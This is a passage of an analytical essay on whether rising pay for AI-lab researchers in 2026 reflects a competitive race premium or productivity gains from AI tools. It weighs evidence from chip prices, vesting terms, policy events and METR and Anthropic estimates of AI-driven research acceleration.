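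The result depends on how easily researchers and chips can replace each other. If this is harder than in that model, more effective researchers soon run short of chips and chip prices rise more than pay, whereas pay rises more if it is easier. Whitfill and Wu's two estimates of this point in opposite directions, so we don't know which result to expect.

It would be more informative if pay rose and chip prices didn't. Provided chip makers hadn't increased production, that would count against a general rise in the value of research. The extra pay might then be denial value or come from the superstar effect.

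The price of getting chips quickly may be a better sign of a race than their average price. According to Anthropic's amended prospectus, quoted by Rijo, compute rented under short-term commitments "currently costs significantly more" than comparable compute under its multi-year contracts. A lab that thought a month's lead was worth billions would pay that surcharge. But Anthropic's revenue also rose from $11.6 billion to $17.0 billion between the second and third quarters, so it may have needed the chips just to serve its customers. Using the surcharge as a test would require knowing how much of the compute went to research.

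Power prices are an even weaker test. They depend on the weather, the price of gas and how quickly utilities can connect new customers, and a data centre uses electricity whether it is training a model or answering users' questions.

### Contracts when people expect automation

Researchers who share Lifland and colleagues' forecast that AI could replace them in 2027 should care a great deal about when they are paid.

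Suppose one lab offers $40 million in shares over four years, a quarter of them at the end of each year, and another offers $15 million at the end of one year. A researcher who expects to work for all four years should take the $40 million. One who expects AI to take over the job after a year would expect only $10 million from the first lab and should choose the second. The amount researchers will give up to be paid sooner is therefore a sign of how long they think their jobs will last.

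The lab's expectations are harder to infer from the contract. American employers can usually dismiss people at any time, and dismissed employees generally lose their unvested shares, so a four-year package doesn't show that the lab expects to need a researcher for four years. Severance terms are better evidence. Researchers who expected automation and could bargain hard would ask to keep their unvested shares if AI replaced them, and a lab that also expected automation would know how expensive that promise was likely to be.

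Expecting a short career can also raise annual pay by itself. Suppose a researcher could earn $1 million a year for ten years in a job that AI won't take over, but couldn't return to it after joining a lab. If the lab job will last only two years, it has to pay $5 million a year to match the $10 million the researcher gives up. Pay is then five times as high even though the researcher is no more productive and the lab has no rivals. (This works only if the other job really is safer. If AI would take both jobs after two years, $1 million a year is enough.)

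A general move to shorter contracts would suggest that people expect either the race or the profession to end soon. A lab that thinks the next 18 months will decide the winner wants its researchers to stay for those 18 months, and might make their pay depend on staying until a particular model is finished. Contracts outside the labs would help separate the two explanations, because researchers at drug companies have a reason to want their money early if they expect automation, but not if they only expect one AI lab to beat another.

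OpenAI's decision to let new employees keep their shares sooner fits both explanations. It would also make sense if OpenAI was trying to make its offers look better than Meta's.

### Events that changed the stakes

The best evidence would come from an event that suddenly changed the value of winning the race without changing anyone's tools. Several events in the autumn of 2026 nearly fit that description.

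On September 29, President Trump and the heads of the main AI companies, including Amodei, Zuckerberg, Musk and Google's Sundar Pichai, signed an accord at the White House. The steps it called for were voluntary, such as setting up internal controls, hiring an outside auditor and having a board committee read the auditor's findings (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Because the accord doesn't limit how fast a lab can go or take anything away from the winner, we would learn very little if pay didn't change after it.

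Anthropic's training delay is more promising. Amodei announced on November 30 that the company had put off training its next model by at least six weeks. Suppose Anthropic had been level with two rivals, and that the delay puts it six weeks behind both. The contest formula in Gan's model then gives these changes:

| | κ = 0.075 per month | κ = 1 per month |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's chance of winning | Falls from 33% to 31% | Falls from 33% to 11% |
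| Anthropic's race premium | Falls by 4% | Falls by 55% |
| Each rival's race premium | Rises by 2% | Rises by 11% |

If Gan's value of κ is right, the effect would be too small to find in pay data. A large drop in Anthropic's offers and slightly higher offers elsewhere would suggest that small leads matter far more than Gan assumes. The test is imperfect because the delayed model would also have helped Anthropic's own researchers. Managers may have expected the rivals to slow down too, in which case the odds would hardly change.

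Proposals in Congress to ban superintelligent AI lower the expected prize of winning the race. If managers thought a ban had a one-in-five chance of passing and would eliminate the prize, the premium should fall by about a fifth. A narrow ban would be a better test than a general pause because labs could still improve and sell ordinary models, whereas a pause would also reduce what they would pay for research without any race.

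The fall in AI shares that autumn is the hardest of these events to use as evidence. Investors may have decided that winning was worth less, or that every AI company was worth less, including the losers. The fall also cut the value of shares labs had already promised, so only the dollar value of new offers would show what labs now thought a researcher was worth.

### Events that changed the tools

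The opposite kind of event gives some researchers a better tool without changing the race. *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) recounts that Anthropic unveiled a model called Mythos Preview in April 2026 but declined to release it to the public. Anthropic's staff had already been using the model by then. If tools drive pay, offers at Anthropic should have risen compared with those at labs that didn't have the model.

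A lab with a better tool than its rivals has probably also improved its odds of winning the race, so comparing pay between labs mixes the two causes. It would be better to compare the pay of people at the same lab who have different tools, since they share the same odds of winning.

The US government may have created such a comparison by accident. CFR's *Why Anthropic is sounding the alarm on the next generation of AI* reports that the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models. If the order covered Anthropic's own foreign staff for long enough, citizens and non-citizens with the same job would have been in the same race with different tools. A gap that opened between new offers to the two groups would measure what the tools were worth. But few employers would change someone's pay over a few weeks without a model, and foreign staff may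 already get worse offers because their visas make it harder to leave.

Anthropic's quarterly accounts are too coarse to test any of this. The third quarter ended the day after the White House accord, and the fourth will combine the effects of the accord, the fall in shares, the company's own flotation and the training delay. Staff cost per person appears to have fallen after employees began using Mythos Preview, but that isn't good evidence against the productivity explanation, since many of the new employees may have been junior. A proper test needs dated offers to individual researchers. The labs certainly have these, and recruiters have some of them.

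### Measuring productivity directly

If we knew how much more research each person was doing, we could divide the rise in lab pay by that increase and treat the result as a first estimate of the race factor, without a comparison group.

Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. It calls this figure "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because the amount of code doesn't measure its quality.

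Kwa tried to estimate how much total research output rises when researchers produce eight times as much code. If they used to spend half their time coding and AI helps only with that, output in the simplest economic model rises by a factor of the square root of eight, or 2.83.

The rise in total output hardly depends on how well extra code can substitute for other work. If extra code is of limited use without more thinking, researchers will cut coding to 17% of their time. To produce eight times as much code in that time, they must be coding about 23 times as fast, which frees many hours for thinking. If code is a good substitute for other work, they will spend 83% of their time on it and need to be only 4.8 times as fast. Total output rises 2.75 times in the first case and 2.91 times in the second.

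A bigger worry is that AI may use more lines of code to do the same job. In an earlier METR trial, developers wrote roughly 1.8 times as much code when they could use AI, although the estimate was very uncertain. Correcting for that, and for AI helping less with the most important code, reduces the gain to about two times. People may also write programs that are barely worth having and that they wouldn't have bothered with before. Kwa's best guess is about 2.5 times, but some colleagues at METR disagree with the assumptions and the conclusion.

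A randomised trial would avoid most of these assumptions. METR ran one in early 2025, randomly choosing which tasks experienced open-source developers could use AI for. The developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had made them about 20% slower, partly because they weren't used to the tools. AI tools have improved a lot since then, so the slowdown is weak evidence about 2026, but the developers' mistake is a good reason to distrust people's own estimates.

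By 2026, METR found that developers were so reluctant to work without AI that it could no longer run the same kind of trial. Researchers could use that reluctance to measure how much work AI saves, by comparing what freelancers charge for the same task with and without it. If freelancers charged $1,000 with AI and $2,000 without it, they would be implying that AI roughly halves the work, though part of the difference might be compensation for boredom. These prices would contain no race premium, because freelancers have no effect on which lab wins.

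Anthropic polled 130 people on its research teams in March 2026, and the median answer was that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have with no AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. METR (2026) reviewed the company's February risk report and found that an earlier staff survey provided little evidence about the level of risk, because of its sample size, how it framed its questions and how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions.

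The most thorough attempt so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about 15 employees and saw internal data on models, compute and headcount. They looked at how fast Anthropic's models were improving on an index of benchmark scores and asked how much of the change was due to AI. They didn't measure output per person.

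According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the benchmarks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from other developers lowered the estimate to 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's older models were better than their scores suggested, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

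Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the change. METR's tentative guess was that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The company said it did this to withhold information that could help other developers go faster, which is a sign that it takes the race seriously.

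Lifland and colleagues' 1.7-fold estimate relies on this assessment, so it isn't independent confirmation. The estimate surprised them. Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was less than 4% even in their most aggressive forecast.

Cotra, who works at METR but wasn't involved in the assessment, argues that if progress has sped up 1.7-fold, each researcher must have sped up far more. Progress comes partly from bigger training runs and partly from better methods, so if training runs aren't growing any faster, methods must improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Finding better methods takes chips for experiments as well as people. If the chips don't speed up either, the people have to work about four to nine times as fast. Since faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, Cotra thinks the true figure might now be around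 ten.

| Source | What increased | By how much |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Code merged per engineer | 8 times |
| Anthropic's staff, in March | Their own output, as they saw it | About 4 times |
| Kwa | Research per person, from help with code alone | About 2.5 times |
| METR | Pace of improvement in Anthropic's models, from all causes | About 2 times |
| Lifland and colleagues | Pace of AI progress, from AI's help alone | About 1.7 times |
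| Cotra | Speed of researchers needed to double progress | Perhaps 10 times |

Kwa's and Cotra's figures are the closest to what a lab would want to know when deciding someone's pay, but they differ by a factor of four. Part of the gap is timing, since Kwa used data from the spring and Cotra used METR's results from the autumn. Even so, the gap is far too large for us to estimate the premium reliably. If lab pay had tripled, dividing by Kwa's 2.5 would give a race factor of 1.2. Dividing by Cotra's ten would give 0.3, which would mean that pay had fallen far behind productivity. That could happen, because a lab that already gets ten times as much research may not value a little more of it as highly. In that case, simple division would be a bad way to find the premium.

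Even the people with the best data disagree about whether dramatic acceleration has already happened. Anthropic had told investors that no existing model met its definition, which is roughly a doubling of progress that is plausibly due to AI. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed that threshold, and Cotra thinks it has now been crossed.

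Anthropic has admitted that it missed earlier accelerations in its own research, and managers are unlikely to raise their offers because of a productivity gain they haven't noticed. If they notice it six months later, pay will jump then, and an outsider might attribute the jump to whatever was happening in the race that month. So if pay doesn't rise as soon as researchers get a new tool, that isn't strong evidence that the tool made no difference.

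If tools explain high pay, pay should be rising faster for people with good judgement than for people who mainly carry out experiments. A larger prize or a higher κ would raise both groups' premiums in the same proportion. The first prediction draws on Anthropic's tests of individual skills, which suggest that its models are better at carrying out a set task than at choosing what to do next. On one task that involved making training code run faster, its models went from a 3-fold speed-up in May 2025 to a 52-fold one in April 2026, while a skilled person needs four to eight hours to get a 4-fold speed-up. When Anthropic picked moments where a researcher had gone off course, Mythos Preview suggested a better next step 64% of the time. At moments when the researcher had chosen well, the models did better only about 20% of the time.

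### Which tests an outsider could run

The best first step is to compare, year by year, the pay of researchers at frontier labs with that of similar people at drug companies and car makers. An economist could do this using only public data. Job advertisements give salary ranges for both groups, and the US government publishes the wages that employers state when they apply for visas for foreign workers. The main gap in these records is shares, which made up about two-thirds of Anthropic's staff costs in the third quarter of 2026, so a premium paid mostly in shares would look much smaller than it was.

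Anyone can use published models to check whether benchmark scores are rising faster across the industry, and whether pay started to rise before or after that speedup. This can't show how much AI contributed to faster progress. But if pay at the labs had doubled well before progress sped up, higher productivity would be a poor explanation for that rise.

A recruiter with several hundred dated offers could check whether labs offer more after a rival catches up with them, which neither the public salary data nor the company accounts can show. One release would be too little evidence, but the labs release models often enough to provide dozens of events in a few years.

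Chip rental prices are easier to get than any recruiter's files, but they rank lower as evidence because both explanations can fit almost any pattern in them. Garden leave and severance terms would be more revealing, but outsiders usually see them only when someone leaks a contract or goes to court.

Only a lab could compare its staff with and without a new model. It could give the model to randomly chosen teams a month early, measure what they achieved, and see whether its managers then tried harder to keep them. A lab in a close race would be reluctant to withhold a useful tool from half its researchers, even for a month. An outside evaluator might learn some of this without an experiment. METR has already seen staffing data at Anthropic and could ask for dated job offers next time, though the company would have reason to redact them, since they would show rivals how much to bid.
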